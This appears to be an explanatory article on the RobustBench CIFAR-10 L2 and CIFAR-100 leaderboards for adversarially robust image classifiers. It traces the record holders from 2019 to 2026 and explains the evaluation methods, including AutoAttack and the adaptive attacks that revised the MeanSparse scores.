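# Robust accuracy on the RobustBench CIFAR-10 L2 and CIFAR-100 leaderboards

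## What the two leaderboards measure

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list. Modern classifiers do this well on ordinary photographs, but someone who knows the network can usually make it pick a wrong class by changing a photograph too slightly for people to notice. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example, and a network is robust to the extent that its answers stay correct under such changes.

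RobustBench is a public set of leaderboards that ranks classifiers by their robustness. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) explained in *RobustBench* that the field needed one because it had produced more than 3,000 papers, and it was often unclear which proposed defences worked and which only made the usual attacks fail. Each leaderboard uses one dataset and limits how much an attacker can change an image. The CIFAR-10 L2 leaderboard allows changes of L2 size up to 0.5, and the CIFAR-100 leaderboard allows changes of L-infinity size up to 8/255.

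### The images

Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton made CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 by labelling part of a larger collection, 80 Million Tiny Images. According to Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in 10 classes. Each class has 5,000 training images and 1,000 test images. The classes are broad categories such as airplane, cat and truck.

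CIFAR-100 has the same number of images as CIFAR-10, at the same size, but divides them into 100 classes in 20 broader groups. Each class has 500 training images and 100 test images, according to a dataset summary from the University of Central Florida. A model therefore has a tenth as many examples of each class to learn from, and must also tell apart classes within the same group. Both test sets have 10,000 images, so each image accounts for 0.01 percentage points of accuracy on either leaderboard.

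### Clean accuracy and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is a worst case. Write $f(x)$ for the class the model picks for image $x$, $y$ for the correct class, and $\Delta$ for the set of changes open to the attacker. Over $n$ test images,

$$\text{robust accuracy}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{\delta\in\Delta}\;\mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\big].$$

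The bracket equals 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Because of the minimum, an image counts as a failure if any change in $\Delta$ leads to a wrong answer. $\Delta$ includes leaving the image unchanged, so robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy.

Computing this quantity exactly is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, as Croce and colleagues point out, and exact methods do not scale to large networks. Researchers instead run an attack, an algorithm that searches $\Delta$ for a change that causes an error. If the search succeeds, the model is not robust on that image. If it fails, either no such change exists or the search missed one, and the image counts as robust in both cases. The measured figure is therefore an upper bound on the true value, and better attacks can lower it. Certification methods give a lower bound by proving that no permitted change alters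 the answer, but these bounds are often far below the true value, and RobustBench does not measure them. In practice, "robust accuracy" means the measured figure, the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly after the attacks tried on it.

The *RobustBench* README, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, lists an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 (a standard image network, here with 28 layers and a width factor of 10) that was not trained against attacks. It has 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 L2 board. A model's attack loss is its clean accuracy minus its robust accuracy, in this case all 94.78 points. Robust models have a much smaller attack loss but are usually less accurate on clean images. A robust model's clean loss is the ordinary model's clean accuracy minus its own. A robust WideResNet-28-10 from the 2021 paper *Fixing Data Augmentation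 to Improve Adversarial Robustness* has 91.79% clean and 78.80% robust accuracy on the same board, so its attack loss is 12.99 points and its clean loss is 2.99.

### How much the attacker may change

The threat model is the set $\Delta$ of changes whose size, measured by a norm, is at most epsilon. RobustBench also assumes that the attacker knows the network completely.

A CIFAR image consists of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. The L-infinity norm of a change is the largest change to any single number. The L2 norm is the ordinary straight-line length: square all 3,072 changes, add them up and take the root. On the CIFAR-100 board every number may move by up to 8/255, or 8 of the 255 steps in a standard image file. A change that uses this allowance in full has an L2 length of

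$$\sqrt{3072}\times\frac{8}{255}\approx 55.43\times 0.0314\approx 1.74,$$

about three and a half times the 0.5 allowed on the CIFAR-10 L2 board. Going the other way, an attacker who spreads an L2 budget of 0.5 evenly can move each number by only about 2.3 steps. Moving numbers by the full 8 steps would exhaust the budget after 254 of the 3,072.

The L2 attacker can use its whole allowance on one number in the image and move it halfway across its range, which the L-infinity limit forbids, so neither attacker's set of allowed changes contains the other's. Over such small distances, though, a network's loss (the measure of error that an attack tries to raise) is roughly linear, so the L-infinity attacker can raise it more unless it depends almost entirely on a few hundred of the numbers or fewer. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a comparison of robust models with ordinary ones, also treats L2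 changes of 0.5 as the weaker threat. The two leaderboards therefore differ in the attacker's strength as well as in the dataset, and a gap between their scores reflects both differences.

Both limits come from earlier literature and were chosen to be small enough that changes within them should not alter the correct label. Croce and colleagues regard robustness to such changes as necessary but not sufficient, and warn that a good score does not guarantee safety in deployment, where attacks can look quite different.

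### Training against the attacker

Nearly all the strong entries come from adversarial training, which Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, trace to a 2018 paper by Madry and colleagues. The idea is to train the model on images altered by an attack, so that it learns to classify them correctly. As a formula it is a minimum over a maximum:

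$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}L\big(g_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $g_\theta$ for the class scores it computes, and $L$ for the loss, which grows as the scores move away from the correct class. The inner maximum is the highest loss an attacker can cause with a permitted change. The outer minimum is taken over the weights, since the trainer wants weights that keep this worst-case loss low.

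The usual way to approximate the inner problem is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Starting at the image or at a random point near it, the algorithm computes how the loss changes with each of the 3,072 numbers, takes a step that raises the loss, and moves the result back into $\Delta$ if the step has left it. Under L-infinity this means clipping each number to within 8/255 of its original value, and under L2 it means shrinking the whole change to length 0.5. After several such steps, the trainer updates the weights to lower the loss on the altered images. This takes several times as much computation as ordinary training because a new attack has to run before every weight update.

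When Croce and colleagues surveyed their leaderboards, the best entries were still variants of this recipe. They improved on it with small changes such as stopping training early, averaging the weights over time and adding extra data (training images beyond the dataset's own 50,000).

### AutoAttack

PGD was also the usual tool for testing defences, and it often let weak ones pass. Croce and Hein blamed its fixed step size and its standard loss function, cross-entropy. They also blamed the habit of relying on one kind of attack. Their remedy, AutoAttack, is a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning for each new model:

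- APGD-CE is PGD on the cross-entropy loss with a step size that adjusts itself. It starts with large steps, halves them when progress stalls, and resumes from the best point so far.
- Targeted APGD-DLR runs the same search with a different loss, which measures the gap between the scores of the correct class and a chosen wrong class relative to the spread among the top scores. Multiplying all of a network's scores by a constant does not affect this loss, whereas it can flatten the cross-entropy gradient to zero and leave PGD with no direction to follow.
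- Targeted FAB searches for the smallest change that carries the image into a chosen wrong class. It succeeds if that change fits within epsilon.
- Square Attack uses no gradients at all. It tries random changes, up to 5,000 queries per image, and keeps those that bring the model closer to an error.

The attacks run in sequence, each on the images that survived the earlier ones, and an image counts as robust only if it survives all four. The variety of attacks matters a good deal. One defence with 93.52% clean accuracy had 89.48% accuracy against APGD-CE alone but 0.00% against targeted APGD-DLR. Croce and Hein tested 49 deterministic models from published papers and measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for all but one, with a difference of more than 10 points for 13 of them. The difference was only 0.09 to 3.92 points for the five CIFAR-10 L2 models in that set,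 and 5.08 and 9.15 points for the two CIFAR-100 models.

AutoAttack's targeted attacks try the nine highest-scoring wrong classes for each image, which covers every wrong class on CIFAR-10 but only nine of the 99 on CIFAR-100. AutoAttack could therefore overstate the robustness of CIFAR-100 models, though the evidence so far suggests that the effect is small. MALT, a 2024 attack by Melamed and colleagues, lowered robust accuracy by only 0.01 and 0.06 points for the two CIFAR-100 entries whose RobustBench scores are based on it.

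Randomness in the attack has little effect on the scores. When Croce and colleagues repeated the evaluation with four random seeds on four models, the standard deviation never exceeded 0.02 points. The finite test set is a larger source of error. With 10,000 images, sampling error is between a third and half a point at the scores typical of the top entries, so small gaps between neighbours in the ranking deserve little weight.

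### Admission rules and score columns

A fixed set of attacks gives trustworthy scores only for models on which those attacks can work properly. RobustBench therefore restricts what it admits:

- The model must have usable gradients. Rounding the input to a few levels, for instance, makes the gradient zero almost everywhere, and gradient-based attacks then fail whether or not the model is robust.
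- It must contain no randomness when it classifies. With randomness, the same image can get different answers on different runs, which changes the very definition of robust accuracy and also makes the gradients noisy.
- It must not run an optimisation loop when it classifies, because computing gradients through such a loop is very difficult or extremely expensive.

Croce and colleagues argue that defences which break these rules often make attacks harder without making the model much more robust, and that testing them properly takes an adaptive attack, one designed for that particular defence. They concede that the restriction could discourage work on whole families of defences, including randomised methods, which can come with mathematical guarantees. The organisers preferred a narrower leaderboard with reliable numbers, and said they would relax the rules if standard tests for the excluded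 kinds appeared. Entrants must also have a public paper and share the trained model, if only privately with the organisers.

AutoAttack can miss successful attacks even on models admitted to the leaderboards, so each board has two robustness columns. AutoAttack accuracy is a model's accuracy under the four standard attacks alone. Best known robust accuracy, which determines the ranking, is the lowest figure from any accepted evaluation, including adaptive attacks by outsiders. On the CIFAR-100 board, MeanSparse has the highest AutoAttack accuracy, 44.78%, but ranks second because an adaptive attack lowered its best known robust accuracy to 42.25%.

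The two columns usually agree to within a few hundredths of a point, but the gap can be large. On RobustBench's CIFAR-10 L-infinity board, a model with a component based on differential equations fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when evaluators reused adversarial images made against the model it was built on. Another model, with an unusual activation function, fell from 18.50% to 7.40% after 30 restarts of Square Attack instead of one. Its original paper had reported 52.4%. The second case led the organisers to add a warning flag, which appears whenever Square Attack lowers the score by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks have run. Square Attack does not use gradients, so it should not beat attacks that do, and when it does, the gradients are probably misleading.

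The boards also have an "extra data" column, which doesn't count synthetic images from a generative model. Entries that used as many as 50 million such images still have a cross in that column, and only a note under the title mentions the synthetic images.

### How current the boards are

Neither board has an entry from after 2024. Bunzel counted 20 robust models on the CIFAR-10 L2 board and 38 on the CIFAR-100 board in July 2026. The README in the April 2025 software package lists the same numbers, so the boards apparently gained no models over those fifteen months. As of August 2025, the open-source software index Ecosyste.ms listed the code repository's last change as 31 March 2025.

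A leaderboard can stop changing because the field has stalled or because few researchers choose to submit models. Submissions to the L2 board had become rare well before 2025. In the list by Croce and colleagues, only three of its 20 robust models come from papers from 2023 or later, compared with ten of the 38 on the CIFAR-100 board. The top score on either board is the best result submitted under the admission rules, and a better model may exist that nobody has entered.

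## CIFAR-10 L2: the record from 2019 to 2026

The best robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 L2 board rose from 69.24% in September 2019 to 84.97% in February 2023, and no later entry has passed that. Four models were the main steps in this record. Engstrom and colleagues released the earliest with a software library. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2020) then raised the best score by a large margin with a bigger network and extra photographs. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021) raised it again, and *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) set the current record. The accuracies below come from Croce and colleagues.

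| Record holder | First posted | Network | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Attack loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engstrom and colleagues | September 2019 | ResNet-50 | 90.83 | 69.24 | 21.59 |
| Gowal and colleagues | October 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | 94.74 | 80.53 | 14.21 |
| Rebuffi and colleagues | March 2021 | WideResNet-70-16 | 95.74 | 82.32 | 13.42 |
| Wang and colleagues | February 2023 | WideResNet-70-16 | 95.54 | 84.97 | 10.57 |

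Attack loss halved because robust accuracy rose by 15.73 points while clean accuracy rose by only 4.71. The record model is more accurate on clean images than the board's ordinary WideResNet-28-10, which scores 94.78%, but it is also larger and was trained on far more images. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier in Bunzel's comparison reaches 99.50%, about four points above the record model.

The early record is a reconstruction, because AutoAttack appeared only in 2020 and the 2019 models were scored afterwards. The order of events within 2020 is also uncertain. Gowal and colleagues named a ResNet-50 by Augustin and colleagues, at 72.91%, as the previous best. The leaderboard now lists a larger model from the same Augustin paper at 78.79%, dated only by its 2020 conference. If that model was public before October 2020, Gowal and colleagues raised the record that month by 1.74 points rather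 than 7.62.

### A larger network and half a million photographs

Gowal and colleagues trained more than 150 models on CIFAR-10 under L-infinity perturbations of 8/255 to find out which parts of adversarial training mattered. They combined the choices that worked and used the same settings to train their L2 models.

They replaced the standard training loss with TRADES, a 2019 method by Zhang and colleagues, which minimises

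$$L\big(g_\theta(x),y\big)+\beta\,\max_{\delta\in\Delta}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(x+\delta),\,p_\theta(x)\big).$$

Here $p_\theta$ is the set of probabilities the network assigns to the classes, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The first term is small when the network classifies the clean image correctly, and the second is small when no permitted change to the image alters the output much. The constant $\beta$ sets the balance between the two terms.

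They also kept a running average $\theta'$ of the network's weights $\theta$ during training and tested the averaged network. After each step, $\theta'$ became $\tau\theta'+(1-\tau)\theta$, with $\tau$ set to 0.995 in the runs with extra data. The network was a WideResNet-70-16 with 267 million weights, compared with 36 million in the common WideResNet-28-10, and it used a smooth activation function called SiLU.

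The extra data came from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection from which CIFAR-10 was drawn. The researchers scored its images with an ordinary classifier, removed duplicates of test images, and kept the 500,000 that best fitted the ten classes. They used the classifier's predictions as labels. The extra images made up 70% of each training batch.

Under L2 changes, the network reached 74.50% robust accuracy without the photographs and 80.53% with them. The two runs differed slightly in batch size and learning-rate schedule, but most of the 6.03-point gain must come from the photographs. The larger network and better training together account for the other 5.26 points of the rise from Engstrom's 69.24%.

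The paper has no L2 test that separates those two, but another entry suggests that size alone helped little when there were only 50,000 training images. Wu and colleagues (2020) used a WideResNet-34-10 with no extra data and a method that also perturbs the network's weights during training. They reached 73.66%, only 0.84 points below the much larger WideResNet-70-16.

The L-infinity tests show the same order of importance. With the full recipe and the extra photographs, going from 36 million to 267 million weights added 3.08 points, while adding the photographs to the largest network raised the score by 8.68. In the basic setting without extra data, TRADES added 1.11 points, weight averaging 1.41 and SiLU 0.80.

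Robust accuracy rose from 57.29% with 200,000 photographs to 59.12% with 500,000, then slipped to 58.89% with a million. That drop is no larger than the variation between repeated training runs, but the second half-million photographs brought no gain. Gowal and colleagues' explanation is that each enlargement of the set adds photographs that fit the ten classes less well.

### CutMix and the first synthetic images

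Rebuffi and colleagues set their record of 82.32% with the same network size as Gowal and colleagues and, like them, used extra real photographs. Their main addition was CutMix, which replaces part of one training image with a piece of another.

This kind of augmentation was an obvious remedy for robust overfitting, a known problem in adversarial training. After a certain point, robust accuracy keeps rising on the training images but falls on new ones. In an L-infinity run without extra data, Wang and colleagues measured robust accuracy of 54.37% at the best point and 45.29% at the end of 400 epochs (an epoch is a pass through as many images as the original training set holds). Nearly all attempts to fix this with augmentation alone had failed before Rebuffi and colleagues found that augmentation helped when combined with weight averaging. It helped less when they also had extra photographs.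 The record entry used extra photographs, so CutMix may explain only part of its 1.79-point lead over the previous record.

Their models that used no outside photographs had more influence on later work. They trained these on a million synthetic images from DDPM, a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 itself. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures and can then turn pure noise into a new picture in many small steps. With the DDPM images, the WideResNet-70-16 reached 80.42%, almost exactly what Gowal and colleagues had achieved with 500,000 real photographs.

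In the same paper, larger networks are more robust to L2 changes. When trained with a million synthetic images, a small ResNet-18 has 75.86% robust accuracy, a WideResNet-28-10 has 78.80% and the WideResNet-70-16 has 80.42%. Even the ResNet-18 scores higher than Gowal's 267-million-weight network, which reached 74.50% without extra data.

### Better synthetic images and longer training

Wang and colleagues tested whether a better diffusion model would give a more robust classifier. They kept nearly all of Rebuffi's training procedure but left out CutMix and replaced DDPM with EDM, a 2022 model. EDM's images are closer to real ones by FID, a standard measure of the statistical distance between generated and real images. Its FID on CIFAR-10 is 1.82, against 3.28 for DDPM. EDM can also generate images of a requested class, so every image comes with a label, whereas a classifier had to predict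 the labels of the DDPM images.

Their paper reports the following robust accuracies under L2 changes, in percent:

| Network | DDPM, 1 million images | EDM, 1 million images | EDM, 50 million images |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | 78.69 | 79.98 | 83.63 |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 80.42 | 81.16 | 84.86 |

Some of these are up to 0.11 points below the board's figures. The paper set the L2 limit at 128/255, or about 0.502, which may explain the difference.

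The better diffusion model added 1.29 points for the smaller network and 0.74 for the larger one, even with half as many epochs and half the batch size. Increasing the number of images from one million to 50 million added about 3.7 points for both. The larger network was only 1.2 points ahead in either case, despite having more than seven times as many weights.

The runs with 50 million images also lasted four to five times as long, so the 3.7 points are not due to the extra images alone. Wang and colleagues separated the two factors only under L-infinity changes, using a WideResNet-28-10. With training fixed at 400 epochs, robust accuracy was 54.37% with no synthetic images, 62.76% with 500,000, 63.35% with a million and 64.53% with 50 million. Going from one million to 50 million images therefore added 1.18 points.

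Longer training helped more, provided there were enough images. With 20 million synthetic images, going from 400 to 2,400 epochs raised robust accuracy from 63.69% to 67.31%. Without synthetic images, going from 400 to 800 epochs lowered it from 54.57% to 53.13%, even with early stopping. A very large set seems to help mainly by letting training continue without robust overfitting.

The record run's training schedule is consistent with this interpretation. Each batch held one original image for every four synthetic ones, and training lasted 2,000 epochs of 50,000 images. The run used each original image 400 times but each synthetic image only 1.6 times on average. With a million synthetic images, the same schedule would have used each of them 80 times.

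Better generated images also improve robust accuracy, but the gain is small once quality is already high. Cutting EDM's sampling from 20 steps to five worsened FID from 1.82 to 35.54 and lowered robust accuracy from 63.35% to 57.78%. With ten steps, FID was 2.48 and robust accuracy was only about half a point lower than with 20. At 20 steps, generating images without specifying a class lowered robust accuracy by 0.90 points.

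In this setting, CutMix lowered robust accuracy from 63.35% to 62.81%, while the standard deviation across five runs of the baseline was 0.12 points. Wang and colleagues suspect that the benefit of augmentation depends on how it is implemented. Another possible explanation is that CutMix and synthetic images both reduce robust overfitting, so CutMix may have little further effect once a million synthetic images have removed it.

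Every record holder since October 2020 has used a WideResNet-70-16. Gowal's version without extra data scored 74.50% and Wang's scores 84.97%, so changes in data and training added more than ten points without a larger network. These changes required more training time and image generation, and Wang and colleagues call it inefficient to need millions of generated images for a dataset as small as CIFAR-10.

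### The disputed record of 2024

In June 2024 a method called MeanSparse appeared to break the record without any new adversarial training. It takes a network that is already robust and inserts an extra operation next to its activation functions. For a feature value $z$ (one of the intermediate numbers that the network computes) with mean $\mu$ and a chosen threshold $T$, the operation is

$$m(z)=\begin{cases}\mu & \text{if } |z-\mu|\le T,\\ z & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

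The reasoning is that small variations around the mean carry little information about the class, but an attacker can exploit many of them at once. Removing them should therefore block part of the attack while barely reducing clean accuracy. Clean accuracy did barely change, at 95.51% for the L2 model against 95.54% for Wang's network, on which the model was evidently built.

Its AutoAttack accuracy was about 87.3%, more than two points above the record. That value follows from Bunzel's average of 76.36% for the AutoAttack accuracy of the board's 20 robust models, if the other 19 have the scores listed for them. But Croce and colleagues list MeanSparse at 84.33%, its best known robust accuracy, which puts it below Wang's network. The same reversal happened on two other boards:

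| Board | Original network (%) | MeanSparse, AutoAttack (%) | MeanSparse, best known (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 L2 | 84.97 | about 87.3 | 84.33 |
| CIFAR-100 L-infinity | 42.66 | 44.78 | 42.25 |
| CIFAR-10 L-infinity | 73.71 | 75.28 | 73.10 |

The likely cause is the flat stretch in $m$. Suppose a feature has mean 0, the threshold is 0.2, and the current image gives the feature a value of 0.15. The operation outputs 0, and it still outputs 0 if a small change to the image raises the feature to 0.16, so the gradient through this feature is zero. Raising the feature to 0.21 would make the output jump to 0.21, but the gradient at 0.15 doesn't reflect that jump, so it doesn't direct a gradient-based attack to raise the feature.

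The network still has usable gradients because many features lie outside the flat stretch. This is probably why AutoAttack overstated robustness by only two or three points. Its gradient-based attacks could still make progress, but the gradients only partly captured how the output depends on the image. Square Attack's random search evidently did not compensate for this.

An attacker who knows about the operation can work around it. For the two L-infinity boards, RobustBench attributes the lower scores to both versions of APGD, the gradient search in AutoAttack, combined with BPDA (backward pass differentiable approximation). The attack runs the real network forwards but replaces the operation with a smooth stand-in when it computes gradients. For MeanSparse, a natural choice is to treat $m(z)$ as $z$, so that every feature contributes to the gradient again. The stand-in affects only the search,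 and an altered image counts as a success only if the real network, with MeanSparse in place, misclassifies it. The L2 score has dropped by a similar amount, about three points, presumably for the same reason.

Croce and colleagues list six MeanSparse models across four boards, and each now scores between 0.26 and 2.13 points lower than the network it appears to modify. These scores rule out the claimed improvement, since the gain vanished once the attack allowed for the flat stretches. They do not prove that MeanSparse makes a network less robust, because each score is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and the modified networks have faced an attack designed for them while most of the originals have not.

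Stronger attacks have lowered the scores of conventional adversarially trained networks much less. MALT barely changed the CIFAR-100 scores of Wang's networks. On the L2 leaderboard, Gowal and colleagues tested their two networks with a different mixture of attacks that used more restarts and an additional targeted method, and the scores fell from 80.53% to 80.45% and from 74.50% to 74.45%.

Adversarially trained networks can still have misleading gradients. In one of Gowal's L-infinity experiments, a WideResNet-70-16 trained with a loss called MART had 71.08% accuracy against 20 steps of PGD but 60.63% against the stronger mixture of attacks. AutoAttack detects such cases, but evaluating MeanSparse required an adaptive attack, so the leader still depends on the accuracy column. Bunzel's July 2026 comparison uses AutoAttack accuracy and ranks MeanSparse as the most robust model on the CIFAR-10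 L-infinity board, at 75.28%. By best known robust accuracy, MeanSparse is second on both that board and the L2 board, where Wang's network has led since February 2023.

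## CIFAR-100: the record from 2019 to 2026

Wang and colleagues hold the CIFAR-100 record too, but with 42.66% robust accuracy instead of 84.97%. They took it from Gowal and colleagues, whose model had led since October 2020. The oldest entry comes from Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019), in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*. RobustBench lists these accuracies:

| Record holder | First posted | Network | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Attack loss (points) |
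|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | January 2019 | WideResNet-28-10 | 59.23 | 28.42 | 30.81 |
| Gowal and colleagues | October 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | 69.15 | 36.88 | 32.27 |
| Wang and colleagues | February 2023 | WideResNet-70-16 | 75.22 | 42.66 | 32.56 |

The table may omit one record. A model by Wu and colleagues has a robust accuracy of 28.86% but is dated only by its 2020 conference. If it was public before October 2020, it held the record for a while by 0.44 points.

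Robust accuracy rose by 14.24 points and clean accuracy by 15.99, so attack loss grew slightly, whereas on the L2 board it halved. An attacker can still change the classification of almost a third of all CIFAR-100 test images from correct to incorrect. However, the share of correctly classified images that remain correct under attack rose from 48% to 57%, so the networks did become harder to fool in relative terms.

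### Pre-training on ImageNet

Pre-training means training a network on another, usually larger dataset before adapting it to the target task. Hendrycks and colleagues used ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. They adversarially trained a network on these images, then on CIFAR-100 for five more epochs.

"Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty" reports that pre-training raised robust accuracy from 24.3% to 33.5% under a 20-step attack and left clean accuracy at about 59%. The pre-trained model's robust accuracy on the leaderboard is 28.42%, measured later with AutoAttack, which is stronger. The 24.3% also comes from the 20-step attack, so the gain under AutoAttack could be larger or smaller than 9.2 points.

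Pre-training gave little robustness if the network faced no attacks during it, or faced attacks aimed at one particular wrong class. After successful pre-training, Hendrycks and colleagues could retrain only the last layer on CIFAR-100 and reach 26.1% robust accuracy, more than full adversarial training from scratch.

They checked whether the benefit came from the many kinds of object that ImageNet shares with the CIFAR datasets. When they removed 153 ImageNet classes related to CIFAR-10, a smaller network lost only 1.04 points of robust accuracy. They did not repeat the check for CIFAR-100, where the overlap could matter more.

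### Extra images and a vision transformer

Gowal's record depended heavily on extra photographs, which added 6.85 points of robust accuracy and 8.29 of clean accuracy, compared with 6.03 and 3.84 on the L2 board. Trained without them, the same network has 60.86% clean and 30.03% robust accuracy. Its robust accuracy is then only 1.61 points higher than that of Hendrycks's much smaller network.

That record stood for 28 months. The best entry from 2021, Rebuffi's WideResNet-70-16 with a million synthetic images, reached 34.64%, which was 2.24 points below Gowal's model. On the L2 board, the equivalent model came within 0.11 points of Gowal's. Rebuffi's L2 record holder, which used real photographs, has no counterpart on the CIFAR-100 board, so 2021 may have passed without a new record partly because of which models the researchers submitted.

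The best entry from 2022 was a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and lets information pass between any two of them, whereas a convolutional network such as a WideResNet combines neighbouring pixels first. Earlier attempts at adversarial training had suggested that transformers were unsuitable for it. In *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal (2022) attributed this to the usual training recipe, which alters the training images heavily to make up for the transformer's lack of built-in assumptions about images.

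On ImageNet, their lighter training recipe raised a small transformer's robust accuracy from 28.70% to 41.78% under L-infinity changes of up to 4/255. Dropping the heavy augmentation accounted for 9.42 points of the gain. Another 3.00 points came from a tenfold increase in weight decay, which pulls the network's weights towards zero. The last 0.66 came from starting with tiny attacks and enlarging them over the first ten epochs.

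For CIFAR-100, Debenedetti and colleagues pre-trained on ImageNet with changes of up to 8/255, adapted the first layers to small images, and trained for 20 more epochs with TRADES. Robust accuracy was 32.19% with 26 million weights, 34.21% with 46 million and 35.08% with 104 million. The largest model has less than half as many weights as Gowal's and higher clean accuracy (70.76%), but its robust accuracy is 1.80 points lower. Debenedetti and colleagues note that it would have ranked second at the time.

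The light recipe contributed little on CIFAR-100. With the standard recipe in pre-training, the small transformer reached 30.97%, only 1.22 points less than with the light recipe. Pre-training itself mattered far more, at least on CIFAR-10, where it raised the small transformer's robust accuracy from 39.49% to 56.14%.

Wang and colleagues finally passed Gowal's score, by 5.78 points, using 50 million synthetic images and no photographs from outside CIFAR-100. Network size made more difference than on the L2 leaderboard. Their WideResNet-70-16 scored 3.89 points higher than their WideResNet-28-10, compared with 1.29 points on L2.

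### A changed loss function

Cui and colleagues, in *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss* (2024), reworked the Kullback–Leibler divergence used in TRADES. Their WideResNet-28-10 has 39.18% robust accuracy, against 38.77% for Wang's network of the same size, and both used 50 million synthetic images. MALT lowered Wang's score by 0.06 points, which accounts for part of this gap. Under AutoAttack alone the lead is 0.35 points, or 35 test images, which is too small to mean much. Clean accuracy improved more clearly, from 72.58% to 73.85%.

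Cui and colleagues also have the best model trained only on the dataset's own 50,000 images, a WideResNet-34-10 with 32.52% robust accuracy. Gowal's larger network reached 30.03% under the same restriction in 2020, so better training methods added about 2.5 points in four years without extra images. The record holder, which uses synthetic images and a larger network, scores ten points higher than Cui's WideResNet-34-10.

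### Mixing an ordinary model with a robust one

Two other entries address the loss of clean accuracy. Both combine Wang's record network with an ordinary ResNet-152 trained on a large outside dataset. *MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes the newer method and compares it with the earlier one, adaptive smoothing.

| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Attack loss (points) |
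|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-152 | 91.38 | 0.00 | 91.38 |
| Wang's network | 75.22 | 42.66 | 32.56 |
| Adaptive smoothing | 85.21 | 38.72 | 46.49 |
| MixedNUTS | 83.08 | 41.80 | 41.28 |

Both methods take a weighted average of the probabilities that the two models assign to each class $i$:

$$q_i(x)=(1-\alpha)\,p_i^{\text{ord}}(x)+\alpha\,p_i^{\text{rob}}(x).$$

The class with the highest $q_i$ wins. Suppose an attacker has made the ordinary model completely certain of a wrong class $j$. Then $q_j=(1-\alpha)+\alpha p_j^{\text{rob}}$, while the correct class $y$ gets only $\alpha p_y^{\text{rob}}$. The correct class still wins if

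$$p_y^{\text{rob}}-p_j^{\text{rob}}>\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}.$$

When $\alpha$ is below one half, the right-hand side exceeds 1 and no lead is large enough, so the robust model needs at least half the weight. On clean images, the ordinary model can correct the robust model's mistakes when the robust model prefers a wrong class by less than this threshold.

Mixing therefore works well if the robust model has a large lead when it is right and a small one when it is wrong. Bai and colleagues found this pattern in a wide range of robust models. Even under attack, these models usually have larger leads when they are right than they have on clean images when they are wrong. Ordinary models, however, often have larger leads on wrong answers under attack than on correct answers for clean images.

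MixedNUTS builds on this pattern. It uses the ordinary model's chosen class but not its confidence. It also transforms the robust model's class scores to widen large leads and shrink small ones. A search over 512 combinations sets the three constants in this transformation, and neither network needs retraining. For CIFAR-100 the search gave $\alpha=0.986$, so MixedNUTS outputs the robust model's class whenever that model's adjusted lead exceeds about 0.014.

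The search also had to keep 98.5% of the robust model's correct predictions under attack above the threshold. That would leave about 42.0% robust accuracy, close to the 41.80% the researchers measured. Adaptive smoothing instead trains a third network to control the mixing. It gains more clean accuracy, 9.99 points compared with 7.86, but loses nearly four points of robust accuracy. Bunzel compared every model on the board with the best ordinary CIFAR-100 classifier, which has 96.08% accuracy. Adaptive smoothing came closest, 10.87 points behind.

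Attack loss is a poor guide to the quality of these models. It is higher for MixedNUTS (41.28 points) than for Wang's network (32.56 points), mostly because MixedNUTS classifies more clean images correctly. A user who seldom faces attacks would probably still prefer MixedNUTS.

Testing MixedNUTS properly required an adaptive attack, because choosing a single class gives no gradient and the score formula has a nearly flat stretch. Bai and colleagues computed gradients on a smooth substitute that largely bypasses the formula. Without this bypass, the measured accuracy was 42.97%, which would have been a record, and Square Attack fooled the model on 12 images that the gradient-based attacks had missed. With the bypass, Square Attack found no such images. Bai and colleagues designed the attack that produced the 41.80% figure, and another group's attack might lower it.

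### A 2026 result from outside the board

Kai Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, reported 43.1% for a modified version of the record network. The method freezes an existing robust network and replaces its final layer, which normally scores each class by a weighted sum of features. The new layer measures how far an image's features are from a typical point for each class. It computes these points partly from running averages over the training data and partly from the batch of images it is classifying.

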